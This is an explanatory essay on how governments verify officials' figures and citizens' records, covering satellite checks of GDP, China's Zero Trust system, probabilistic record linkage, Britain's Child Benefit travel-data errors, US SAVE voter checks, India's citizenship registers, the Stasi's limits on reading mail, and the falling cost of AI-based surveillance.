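A government can avoid relying on its officials' figures by measuring something they do not control. The economist Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, did this for whole countries. He compared the growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, with the growth in the light that satellites record at night. In simplified form, his method estimates this equation:

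ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + β × ln(lights) + θ × autocracy × ln(lights)

Here β measures how much reported GDP rises with light in a democracy, and θ measures how much more it rises in an autocracy. If β is 0.3, a 10% increase in light goes with about 3% more reported GDP in democracies. If the same increase goes with 4.05% more in autocracies, their reported growth is 35% higher than expected from their light, which is roughly the gap Martinez found. An autocracy that grew by 4% a year would then report 5.4%, and after ten years its reported GDP would be 14% larger than its actual GDP.

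Martinez still found the gap after accounting for many innocent reasons why light might follow output differently in autocracies, such as the kind of industry they have or how many homes have electricity. According to a 2018 draft of the paper, the gap widens when governments have more to gain from exaggerating: in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes too rich for some foreign aid and no longer benefits from looking poor. He told the Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago that autocracies do not seem to inflate their trade figures, which their trading partners also record. The exaggeration is mostly in public investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot easily check.

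Martinez's method compares autocracies with democracies, which may also exaggerate their growth. The economist Ho Fai Chan and his co-authors found that when democracies overstated growth by 1%, support for the governing party later rose by about 0.5%. The 35% is therefore the amount by which autocracies exaggerate more than democracies. It is also an average, so it cannot prove that a particular country lied in a particular year.

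Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, applied the test to 292 Chinese city governments between 2011 and 2019 and found that the cities overstated growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points. In Liaoning province, the governor admitted in 2017 that local governments had falsified their fiscal data for 2011–2014. The researchers also found that after cities began publishing economic figures on WeChat, overstatement fell by an average of 0.49 points, or about a fifth. It fell in cities where people often sued the government or commented on its message boards, and rose where they rarely did. The size of the average effect is uncertain, since a second statistical method gave an estimate six times larger, but the pattern suggests that publishing figures reduces overstatement only if people are willing to challenge them.

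China's local governments calculated their own GDP until 2020, and the central government now does this. In its plan for 2026–2030, published in September 2026, the National Bureau of Statistics keeps this arrangement and still promises action against officials who inflate, conceal or refuse to report data. Five days before the plan came out, the Party's discipline commission and the finance ministry published six cases of hidden local government debt (Cheng 2026, *China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations*).

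### Zero Trust

Software can also compare officials' reports with records about the officials themselves. The best-known attempt is Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies built to catch corruption. Stephen Chen described it in a 2019 South China Morning Post report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. It could search more than 150 government databases for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, a new car, or a bid for a public contract in the name of a relative or friend. It alerted the authorities if the calculated probability of corruption passed a set threshold. Disciplinary officials had trained it by labelling suspicious entries from past cases. It could also compare satellite images with spending records to check whether a village road that the government had paid for existed.

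The developers tried it in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote ones, to avoid provoking powerful officials. Between 2012 and early 2019 it helped catch 8,721 people, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. That is a modest total. The Party and government disciplined more than 1.4 million people over roughly the same period, and the trial covered about 1% of the country. If cases were spread evenly, ordinary inspectors would have caught about 14,000 people there without it, though poor counties may have fewer officials than average.

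Several governments in Hunan, including Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, switched the system off without explaining why. One researcher on the project suggested they might not feel comfortable with the new technology. An inspector in Ningxiang, which still used the system, said his office was under enormous pressure. In Xiushui county in Jiangxi, no officials wanted to hand over their data, but they usually gave in "with a bit of pressure".

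The system was probably turned off largely because officials disliked being watched, but they also had better objections. No law authorized a computer program to search protected databases. According to one researcher, the system was also poor at explaining why it had flagged someone, so an innocent official would have had trouble answering the accusation. Whatever the officials' reasons, the governments being checked had enough control over the system to turn it off.

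Discipline inspectors have since used AI on narrower targets. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) reports that in March 2025 inspectors in Suihua, a north-eastern city, used DeepSeek's language model to examine payments to elderly people and found a network of fraudulent claims. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that a watchdog in Zhejiang detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets, after software flagged several tenders. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan to pass bribes to members of bid evaluation committees. In January 2026 the Party's discipline commission endorsed wider use of AI and big data, with an emphasis on legal rules (Yang, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). Subsidy lists and tenders are easier to check than an official's whole life, and the inspectors who run these searches have little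 reason to stop them.

### Machines that write reports and machines that check them

AI also makes false reports easier to write. The Henan branch of the China Democratic League, one of the minor parties allowed to advise the Communist Party, collects reports on public opinion for the government. It found that several of them contained cases and figures that AI had invented and nobody had checked, according to an OECD database of AI incidents, which recorded the case in August 2026. The database's summary is machine-written, so its details may be unreliable.

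Around 2024, some Chinese officials used robots to produce the handwritten reports required by their superiors, who caught a few of the officials because the writing was suspiciously uniform, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's bureaucrats turn to AI, handwriting robots to cope with official paperwork*. Language models leave fewer such clues because they can word every report differently. They have also cut the time needed to prepare a customised document in Shenzhen's Futian district from five days to minutes, according to district reports cited by Sixth Tone.

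Ran Aobo, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Institute for Urban Governance and Sustainable Development, recommends using AI to reduce local officials' paperwork. He blames the excessive paperwork on superiors who set unrealistic goals and subordinates who try to please them. AI would save subordinates time and let them describe success more convincingly, but it would not make the goals more realistic.

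Many planned uses of AI in government are for checking records. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a list of more than 100 such plans from the city of Xiamen, and most involve finding anomalies, errors or omissions in large datasets. These checks catch a village report whose totals do not add up, but they can miss an invented report whose numbers are consistent with one another.

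*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, a 2025 machine learning paper, proposes a way to look for lies that are consistent on paper. Its example is Medicare Advantage, the American scheme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. An insurer may report more illness because its patients really are sicker or because it is exaggerating. Real illness has effects, such as higher treatment costs, that a false diagnosis lacks. Suppose a disease adds $1,000 a year to a patient's costs in data from people with no reason to lie, but an average of only $700 among an insurer's reported cases. If false cases add nothing, about 30% of the insurer's reports of the disease are false. The same reasoning could apply to harvests or schools, provided the government has some honest data for comparison and the officials who report a figure do not also report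 the effects used to check it.

Software can also mistake legitimate records for fake ones. In April 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency, then led by Elon Musk, announced that tens of thousands of people recorded as over 115, under five or not yet born had claimed unemployment benefits. According to Liu and boyd (2026), in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, civil servants had created these records deliberately, with encouragement from the Department of Labor, to help them deal with fraud. Nobody was receiving money under them, but an automated audit would have flagged every one. Liu and boyd argue that auditors should ask what a record is for before they call it fake, a question that someone who knows the office can usually answer quickly.

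### Instruments, thresholds and unwelcome findings

Automatic measurement can remove many opportunities to lie. A reading sent straight from an instrument to the capital bypasses the county and provincial officials who could change it. But people can still falsify it by tampering with the instrument or influencing whoever runs it. In Xi'an, environmental officials had cotton yarn stuffed into air-quality monitors so that they would record cleaner air, and a court jailed several people for it in 2017. In September 2026 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

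Officials can also distort the results without altering the data. They can make a city's air look cleaner by moving a monitor from a ring road to a park, or reduce the number of alarms by changing the threshold that triggers them. Zero Trust's threshold determined how many officials it flagged to its operators, so raising it would have protected some of them.

Satellites are harder to tamper with, but officials might still influence what the satellites record. Night-time light is a good check on GDP partly because mayors aren't promoted for it. If Beijing ranked cities by brightness, mayors would have a reason to leave the street lamps on all night. A government could reduce the problem by checking several measures without announcing which ones, but this would make it harder for officials to challenge a mistaken result.

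Accurate measurement also does not help leaders who refuse to accept the results. East Germany's rulers often rejected reports from their own secret police, the Stasi. The Soviet census of 1937 found fewer people than Joseph Stalin had publicly led the country to expect, partly because millions had died in the famine of 1932–33. His government suppressed the results and, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, executed the officials in charge. A new census in 1939 produced a higher total.

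## Joining records from different agencies

Beijing can check a county's growth figures against satellite images, but to check a claim about one person, such as a parent's claim to live in Britain, an official has to find that person in another agency's files. Deciding whether entries in two files refer to the same person or thing is called record linkage. A shared ID number makes it easy. In Denmark, for example, doctors and tax clerks identify a resident by the same ten-digit number. Agencies without a shared number have to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, misspell and change.

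### How the evidence adds up

In 1959 the Canadian geneticist Howard Newcombe and his colleagues used a computer to link birth and marriage records. Ten years later the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the idea into a general method, which was still widely used when *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) summarised it. The method compares two records field by field and uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because clerks make typing errors and people move or marry. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

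When a field agrees, the odds that the two records belong to one person go up by a factor of *m/u*. When it disagrees, they change by a factor of (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is less than 1. These are plausible values for four fields:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/25,000 | 23,750 | 0.05 |
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.10 |
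| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 1/5,000 | 4,000 | 0.20 |

Suppose a tax office and a benefits office each hold a file on the same million people. Pairing every entry in one file with every entry in the other gives a trillion pairs, of which only a million are true. Before anyone compares a single field, the odds that a given pair is true are therefore about one to a million. If the birth date and surname agree, they become

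(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 23,750 × 90 ≈ 2.1

or about 2 to 1. Counting the pairs gives the same answer. About 855,000 true pairs agree on both fields, but so do 400,000 false ones, because there are so many chances for a coincidence. An office that joined every such pair would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

If the first name also agrees, the odds rise to about 190 to 1. But if the office required all three fields to agree, it would miss 230,000 of the million true pairs because of errors and name changes. Adding up the evidence from each field works better. If a woman took her husband's surname, that field will disagree, but the odds are still more than 800 to 1 if her birth date, first name and postcode agree.

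An office then sets two thresholds. It joins the pairs that score above the upper one, keeps separate those that score below the lower one, and gives the rest to a clerk. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains Fellegi and Sunter's proof that, for any error rates the office accepts, this rule leaves the fewest undecided pairs.

The calculations assume that fields agree or disagree independently, which is false for twins, who share a birth date, a surname and often an address. They also use an average *u*, which is unfair to people with common names. If 5% of the population shares a surname, agreement on that surname and the birth date gives odds of a true match of about 0.4 to 1. If one person in 10,000 has the surname, the odds are more than 200 to 1. An office that applies one rule to everybody will make most of its false matches among people with common surnames, who in many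 countries belong disproportionately to particular ethnic groups.

Larger files make coincidences more common. With 100 million people in each file, the starting odds fall to one in 100 million, and agreement on birth date, surname and first name raises them to only about 2 to 1, rather than 190 to 1. American states had this problem with Crosscheck, a programme led by Kansas that compared their voter lists on those three fields to find people registered twice. In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated that one of Crosscheck's suggested rules for removing duplicates could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

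### Flights out and no flights back

Even a correct match can mislead if officials misunderstand what the other agency recorded. Britain pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants must live in the country, with a few exceptions. A parent may have no contact with HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so HMRC often failed to notice when families emigrated. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families.

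In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared them with airline passenger data and returned those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff looked up each match in the payroll tax system and dropped the roughly 12% who were still working in Britain. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 while it made enquiries, and found 61% of them ineligible.

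From August 2025 HMRC did the same on a larger scale and suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them, about 14,000 families, were eligible and that 38% were not. HMRC let many people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of the 59% may live abroad. It also ended payments to people who never replied, so some of the 38% may have been eligible.

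A few travel records belonged to the wrong person, but most of the errors came from misinterpreting the records. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports the case of Sharna Vincent, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and cancelled it because of a serious illness. A letter about their supposed departure came two years later. The data also covered only flights. Someone who flew from Belfast and came home by ferry, or flew back to Dublin and drove across the border, had a flight out and no flight back, which officials treated as evidence that the person was still abroad.

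HMRC had known that the travel data could not settle where somebody lived, so the pilot included the payroll check. HMRC dropped it from the start of the process because experienced staff were not yet available and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead. The Home Office data also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months, so each family had more trips that could produce an error. This change was unplanned, and HMRC did not notice it at first because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before.

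HMRC did identify about 9,000 apparently ineligible claimants from the data, and it estimates that stopping their payments saved £60 million. In March 2026 HMRC started again with 50 new cases a week, restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail crossings, and gave claimants a month to reply before stopping any payments.

### Citizens who used to be foreigners

Records can also disagree because they date from different years. Since 1986, American agencies have used a Department of Homeland Security system called SAVE to check the immigration status of noncitizens who apply for benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded it to check voters. DOGE, which was then pushing to combine federal databases, carried out the expansion with the department, according to *DOGE and state voter rolls*, an analysis by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. By November 2025 DOGE no longer existed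 as a central office, but SAVE was still being used to check voters.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes the new procedure. An election office uploads each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number, and can do so for many voters at once. The Social Security Administration looks for the person in its files and returns their citizenship status. SAVE then either confirms that the voter is a citizen or requests more information. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the election office has to ask the voter for proof.

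A partial Social Security number usually means the last four digits. About 10,000 babies are born in the United States on a typical day, and there are 10,000 possible endings. On average, then, about one other person shares a voter's birth date and last four digits, and agencies have to use the name to tell the two apart.

Even when SAVE finds the right person, the Social Security file may be out of date. For decades, immigrants who became citizens had to tell the Social Security Administration themselves, and if they did not, it went on listing them as foreigners. The Texas Tribune reports that more than half of the voters SAVE flagged as noncitizens in Boone County, Missouri, were citizens. When an election official there checked the flagged voters, she found that one man's registration form had the initials of a member of her staff, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony.

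The first systematic study of SAVE, published in December 2026 by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found fewer mistakes. *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that SAVE flagged only 0.018% of the voters it checked. At least 22% of those flagged were citizens, and the centre believes the true share is higher. The centre still considers SAVE useful as a first screen, according to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026). That seems fair, since the system confirms most voters without troubling them.

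The larger group to worry about is voters SAVE can't classify. According to figures reported by ProPublica, it could not find or could not decide about 3.1% of voters, nearly eighty times the 0.04% it identified as noncitizens. By January 2026 officials had run 49.5 million registrations through the system. At the same rate, about 1.5 million of those voters would have had no clear result. If an election office cancels the registrations of people who don't answer its letters, a citizen can lose the vote because of a gap in a federal file.

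A small error rate in matching records can produce a large false total. In August 2026 the Census Bureau published a comparison of 128 million records of people who voted in 2020 with federal files. It reported that more than 24,000 of the voters were noncitizens, or about one in 5,300. The records lacked unique identifiers, and the bureau gave no error rate for its matches. If it wrongly matched just one voter in 5,300 to a noncitizen with a similar name and birth date, the whole total could be false. Experts interviewed in *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (Wang, Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026) raised this possibility. The bureau reported 400 noncitizen voters in Georgia, where a 2024 state audit had found fewer than a dozen noncitizens who had ever voted.

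People can correct false matches by reviewing each case, but this takes time. A whistleblower alleges that the Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to each investigate 40 suspected unlawful voters a day, according to a September 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026). That would allow about 12 minutes per person, which is not long enough to write to a voter and wait for a copy of a naturalisation certificate.

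Supporters of SAVE want to give it more data, and one told the Washington Times (2026) that the government should link it with tax records. A critic answered that old data could not be repurposed in this way. Tax records may be harder to link than either expects. In the summer of 2025, immigration officials asked the tax agency for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the agency matched only about 47,000. A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the expanded SAVE was unlawful, and by September the dispute had reached the Supreme Court.

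### Proving descent in India

India has tried to link people to records of their parents and grandparents. Assam, a north-eastern state next to Bangladesh, updated its National Register of Citizens between 2015 and 2019 under the Supreme Court's supervision. To qualify, applicants generally had to show that they or an ancestor had been in India before 25 March 1971, the day before Bangladesh declared independence. Officials digitised the 1951 register and the voter lists up to 1971 so that families could search for an ancestor. Each applicant then needed another document to prove descent from that person.

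Applicants could falsely claim someone else's grandfather as their own, so officials had them list their relatives, and software compared the family trees of everyone who named the same ancestor. If one brother left another off his list, both might have to attend a hearing.

About 33 million people applied to be on the register. The draft of July 2018 left out four million of them, and the final list of August 2019 left out 1.9 million, or 5.8%. So more than two million people got onto the register only after they or their relatives had challenged the draft. Married women had particular trouble. Many had left their parents' village as teenagers without a birth certificate or school record, so the only document linking them to their father was a certificate from a village council. Nearly three million married women relied on these. A court in Assam rejected the certificates, but the Supreme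 Court later allowed them, subject to checks.

People left off the final list could appeal to a tribunal, but only after receiving an official rejection notice. By 2025 the authorities had not sent any. Four years' work on the register by some 50,000 staff had led neither to the excluded people's removal nor to a decision that they could stay.

The Election Commission of India adopted a similar method in June 2025, when it began rebuilding the country's voter lists, starting in the state of Bihar. Voters in most states had to find themselves or a relative on the list from the last such revision, in the early 2000s. The commission had good reason to revise the lists, which had accumulated dead people, people who had moved and duplicate registrations. In Telangana it deleted 7.3 million of the 33.8 million names, according to *ECI Software May Delete Six Lakh More Names* (Nizamuddin, 2026).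 Many of those deletions were probably correct.

But the commission's software also flagged voters for what officials called "logical discrepancies": their father's name did not match the old list, they were less than 15 or more than 50 years younger than a parent, or they shared a parent with more than five other voters. These can be signs of an invented family link, but they also occur in real families. The Deccan Chronicle editorial *Voters Cannot Be Termed Discrepancies, EC Must Act* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's remark that variations in surname spelling and in the age gap between parents and children are normal in India.

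In West Bengal the software flagged about 13.6 million voters. The chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, complained in January 2026 that the commission had used AI tools to digitise the 2002 lists, introducing errors that made genuine voters' records look inconsistent. A misread letter in a 2002 list can produce the same mismatch as a false claim made in 2026.

Many of the flags in Delhi were mistaken. The commission marked nearly 3.3 million entries there as discrepancies or as people with no link to the old list, according to webindia123's *Delhi SIR* (2026). The newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that by 25 October 2026 the commission had reinstated about 2.95 million voters, or about 90%. Earlier that month it had ordered a special drive to restore wrongly excluded voters in 20 states. The rapid reversal suggests that the commission could have resolved most of these cases before dropping anyone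 from the draft list.

### What language models add

Software that compares names usually scores how similar their letters are. Names in different scripts have no letters in common, so the software treats them as different even when they belong to the same person, as *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) points out. The same happens when an official abbreviates a name or types it into the wrong box. Bengali families called Mukherjee in English are often called Mukhopadhyay in Bengali, and the two names still don't look much alike after transliteration.

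A language model's training text includes both forms, so the model can match them as one surname. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) tests a method that uses such models without any examples labelled for the task. On lists of people, cities, organisations, publications and political parties in several languages, it matched or outperformed methods that needed extensive labelling. It runs on freely available models and finishes typical jobs in minutes. For Indian identity records, *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) trains a model first to recognise the parts of a personal name, such as a given name or a father's name, and then to decide whether two names belong to the same person. The paper reports high precision, meaning that most of the pairs the model accepted were true matches.

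Suppose that in the earlier example one file is in Bengali and the other in English, and ordinary software recognises the surnames of only half the true pairs, so *m* is 0.5. An office that requires the birth date and surname to agree will find 475,000 of its million people. With a model that recognises 95% of the surnames, it will find about 900,000. But the 400,000 false pairs will remain, because they are different people who share a surname and a birth date. If the model is also more lenient, so that different people's surnames match twice as often, there will be 800,000 false pairs, and the odds that a match is true will fall to about 1.1 to 1.

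Models therefore need other fields to narrow the comparison. Suppose a model wrongly accepts one in 1,000 non-matching pairs, which would look excellent on a typical test set with thousands of pairs. Comparing everybody in one file with everybody in the other would mean judging a trillion pairs and would produce a billion false matches. If the office submits only pairs with the same birth date, the model judges about 41 million and accepts around 40,000 false ones. At a hundredth of a cent per pair, this also cuts the cost from $100 million to about $4,000. However, the office would miss people whose birth date is wrong in one file.

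AI also reduces the work of writing programs that connect agencies' systems. Xinyang linked 27 information systems for its grid workers, which would have taken 351 converters if each pair had its own. Programmers avoid this by translating everything into a common format, but they still have to work through 27 sets of old tables, often without documentation. AI agents can now do much of that work, including on systems written in languages that few programmers still know.

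The agents will work faster than anyone can find out what the tables mean. A program can correctly convert "departure date" from one system to another without anyone knowing that some passengers never departed. HMRC's five-year window was this kind of mistake, because the software ran normally and returned a plausible number of matches. Someone who knows how an agency collects its data has to explain the data to the people who use it elsewhere.

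Models could improve the checks that follow a match. HMRC dropped its payroll check because distinguishing a current job from a pension or a foreign employer took judgement. A language model could probably have examined all 23,794 cases within a day. When HMRC later trained staff to do a simplified version of the check, it reinstated 5,327 payments, more than a third of those wrongly suspended. About 8,700 eligible families would still have needed other proof, since payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or not in paid work.

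Many of SAVE's mistakes might be avoidable, because the Department of Homeland Security keeps naturalisation records that better matching would connect with outdated Social Security files. But no model can find a record that nobody made. Children can become American citizens automatically when a parent naturalises, and many never get a certificate of their own. Unless they later apply for one, or for a passport, there may be no federal record of their citizenship, and the election office will have to ask them for their parents' papers.

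## Reading text, speech and images at scale

When an election office asks a voter for her parents' papers, somebody has to read them and work out what they mean. Governments have never been able to pay for much of this work, and they use forms partly to avoid it. A clerk can read a ticked box in a second, but may need ten minutes to read a letter explaining how a marriage ended in another country.

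Agencies that collected more than they could process fell behind. *»Big Data« als Vision* (Bergien, 2017) describes a case at West Germany's domestic intelligence service, where the head of the enquiry desk admitted in July 1973 that he had about 40,000 unanswered requests for checks on individuals. Requests about Arab travellers had soared since the attack on the Munich Olympics the previous September, and military counter-intelligence was sending 4,500 to 5,000 requests a week on magnetic tape. The service also held the membership files of the far-right NPD, but nearly 9,000 of the names were not yet in its computer.

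Much better computers did not solve the problem for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which was collecting communications data in bulk when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, James Ball (2026), a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the leak, recalls that after spending billions, the only success the agency could show Congress was its part in catching one donation of $8,500 to the Somali armed group al-Shabab. He thinks the agency, in trying to collect everything, gathered more than it could analyse.

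### How much the Stasi could read

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, relied on people to monitor the population. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, according to the Stasi Records Archive. In a country of about 16.4 million, that was one employee or informant for every 59 people. Its staff opened mail, tapped telephones and secretly searched flats.

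Even so, it could not read all the mail. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, officers in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at the country's 15 letter-sorting offices, where they went through all the letters and picked out those that matched their instructions. From the 1970s they had machines that opened and resealed envelopes. But reading a letter takes minutes, compared with a second for an envelope, so the officers chose most letters by what was on the envelope.

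The Stasi left 111 kilometres of files, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives*. About 12 kilometres of these are index cards, from some 5,700 indexes. Computers helped the Stasi find a person's file. An officer checking whether it had anything on somebody waited four or five weeks for an answer in the late 1960s, but only a few days by the late 1980s. Such checks rose from 2.2 million in 1968 to 14.6 million in 1988, nearly one for every inhabitant of East Germany.

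The computers did not read the files, though. The Stasi planned a central database that would show officers connections they had not thought to ask about, but Bergien found that only a few people could use it. Others saw little reason to type in what they knew, and in 1987 an official was still reminding colleagues that they had a duty to do so. County offices sent their requests by courier until the late 1980s.

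Reading also includes interpreting facts, and the Stasi was worse at this than at gathering them. In *Out of Sight*, a study of the Stasi's industrial espionage, the historian Jonathan Zatlin argues that the agency undermined its own intelligence by separating observation from interpretation.

### What East Germany's leaders knew

In 1989 the Stasi knew the opposition very well. It had informants in every opposition group and tapped many of the leaders' telephones. On 30 May it correctly told the Communist Party leadership that the opposition was still fairly small. In September it described how the groups were reorganising, including the founding of New Forum, which became the best known of them.

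The Stasi's central evaluation group wrote 239 reports on domestic affairs for East Germany's leadership in 1989. Erich Honecker, who led the country until 18 October, received 50 of them. His handwritten marks show that he saw them, but not how seriously he took them. The historian Daniela Münkel compared the reports with the minutes of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and found just one meeting in 1989 that drew directly on a Stasi report, about protests planned around the local elections in May. There had also been one such meeting in 1976, about a motorcycle factory that was polluting a river. Münkel (2024), in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, concludes that the leaders' failure to respond did not come from a lack of information. The Stasi's reports also described the real state of the economy more or less clearly during the 1980s, according to Malycha (2014), in *Staatssicherheit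 und Wirtschaftskrise*.

Her own evidence suggests one qualification, which is that the Stasi did not tell politicians everything it understood. In its reports to them, it tended to blame unrest on Western media and the "class enemy". It put its more accurate explanations, such as shortages, censorship and the ban on travel, mainly in a separate series on the public mood, which until October went mostly to its own senior officers. On 10 October the head of the evaluation group held back a long report on the demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg that was meant for members of the Politburo.

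The Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, passed on bad news when it was useful to him. The day before the Politburo forced Honecker out, Mielke sent a report on the worsening public mood to Egon Krenz, Honecker's challenger, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. At the end of October, the Stasi advised against suppressing New Forum indiscriminately. On 7 November, two days before the Berlin Wall opened, it delivered its usual quarterly statistics on cross-border traffic.

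The time it took to read letters therefore limited how many people the Stasi could examine individually, and software that read every letter would have found many more people who complained about the government. But the leaders did not need every letter to learn why the public was angry. A random sample of 1,000 letters is enough to estimate the share that complain about the travel ban to within about three percentage points, and at 250 words a letter one person can read them in just over two working days. In 1989 the leaders already knew why the public was angry. To address that anger, they would have had to open the border or hold honest elections, and for most of the year they were unwilling to do either.

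### What it costs to read everything

A government that wants to find individuals gains far more from cheap reading. Suppose ten million people each write 1,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, or ten billion words in all. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 83,000 people, nearly as many as the Stasi's full-time staff. At $20,000 each, they would cost about $1.7 billion a year.

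An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English has about 1.3 tokens per word, so the model would have to process 13 billion tokens a day. In 2025 Google and OpenAI each sold a small model for $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, reading everything would cost $1,300 a day, or about $475,000 a year, which is less than five cents per person watched.

The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because the model also needs instructions and companies charge more for the text it writes than for the text it reads. Writing a 50-word note on every person every day, at $0.40 per million tokens of output, would add about $260 a day. Reading the same text with a far more capable model, at $3 per million tokens of input, would cost $39,000 a day, still less than 1% of the human readers' pay.

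Speech is more expensive because software has to transcribe it first. At 150 words a minute, ten billion words take about 67 million minutes to say. OpenAI charged $0.006 a minute when it opened its transcription service to developers in 2023. At that price, transcription would cost $400,000 a day, about 300 times the cost of reading the same words as text. A government could pay much less by running free transcription software on its own computers. It would still need to obtain the words, which is hard when people talk in a kitchen or use an encrypted app.

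Models have also become fairly reliable at classifying text. When tested on whether a post is about politics, which side it takes or whether it is hostile, the best models often agree with trained human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other. They do worse with irony, with slang that a group invents to avoid being understood, and in languages with little text online. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also change the answers.

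Language models can also identify some anonymous authors. Older software compared writing style, such as how often someone used certain common words. A model can collect facts that a person reveals across hundreds of posts, such as a job, a town, a degree or a conference they attended, and then search the web for someone who fits them. In experiments in 2026, systems of this kind matched many pseudonymous accounts to the right people with few false matches. Each search costs perhaps a few dollars, far more than reading a day's messages. At $3 each, unmasking ten million accounts would cost $30 million, but unmasking 500 accounts that criticize the government would cost $1,500.

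The government would still need many human readers. If the model flagged one person in a hundred, officials would have to check 100,000 people's messages each day. At four minutes per person, that would take 833 readers, a hundredth of the original number. Predicting which of those people will commit a crime is much harder than reading what they wrote.

### What governments are using

The most detailed public evidence comes from China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that AI now does much of the online censorship there. It scans huge volumes of posts, flags likely violations and deletes banned material within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors show that companies still hire people for the political and cultural judgement that the software lacks.

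ASPI's main finding about languages is that the Chinese state is developing, and in some cases testing, systems to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. China's commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle these languages poorly. The four groups total fewer than 26 million people in a country of 1.4 billion, and some of their members do not use the language, so companies have little reason to pay for a good model and the government is paying instead. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in all four languages. One of its goals is a platform that detects topics, tracks their spread, judges the feelings expressed in text, pictures and video, and issues warnings. In June 2025 the city of Lhasa announced a project on Tibetan models, which it linked to "long-term stability".

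Many of the same tools could work abroad. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and the laboratory says its monitoring research covers both minority regions in China and countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Tools that process these languages also have ordinary uses. In 2025 DeepSeek launched a government service platform for the border city of Khorgos that answers residents in Uyghur, Kazakh, Russian and Chinese.

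Most of this evidence consists of laboratory websites, purchase notices and statements of purpose. It shows that the government wants these systems and is paying for them, but not how well they read Tibetan. *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (Semafor, 2025) quotes one of the researchers, who told the Washington Post that AI lets the Communist Party "monitor more people, more closely, with less effort". This claim is well supported for Chinese, but for the minority languages it still describes an aim.

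Software also reads images. A company and a university in China built a satellite that analyses its photographs in orbit. It was launched in 2018 to serve Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, and its developers listed agriculture, tourism and security among its uses. The satellite passes over the region's highways and border areas, and in 2019 one of its developers helped build a traffic-monitoring system that used it.

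Less is known about intelligence agencies elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, had to rely on leaks, vague purchase notices and public statements, mostly from Britain. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. In 2025 Britain gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI. In the United States, news organisations reported a government plan to use AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students and revoke some of their visas.

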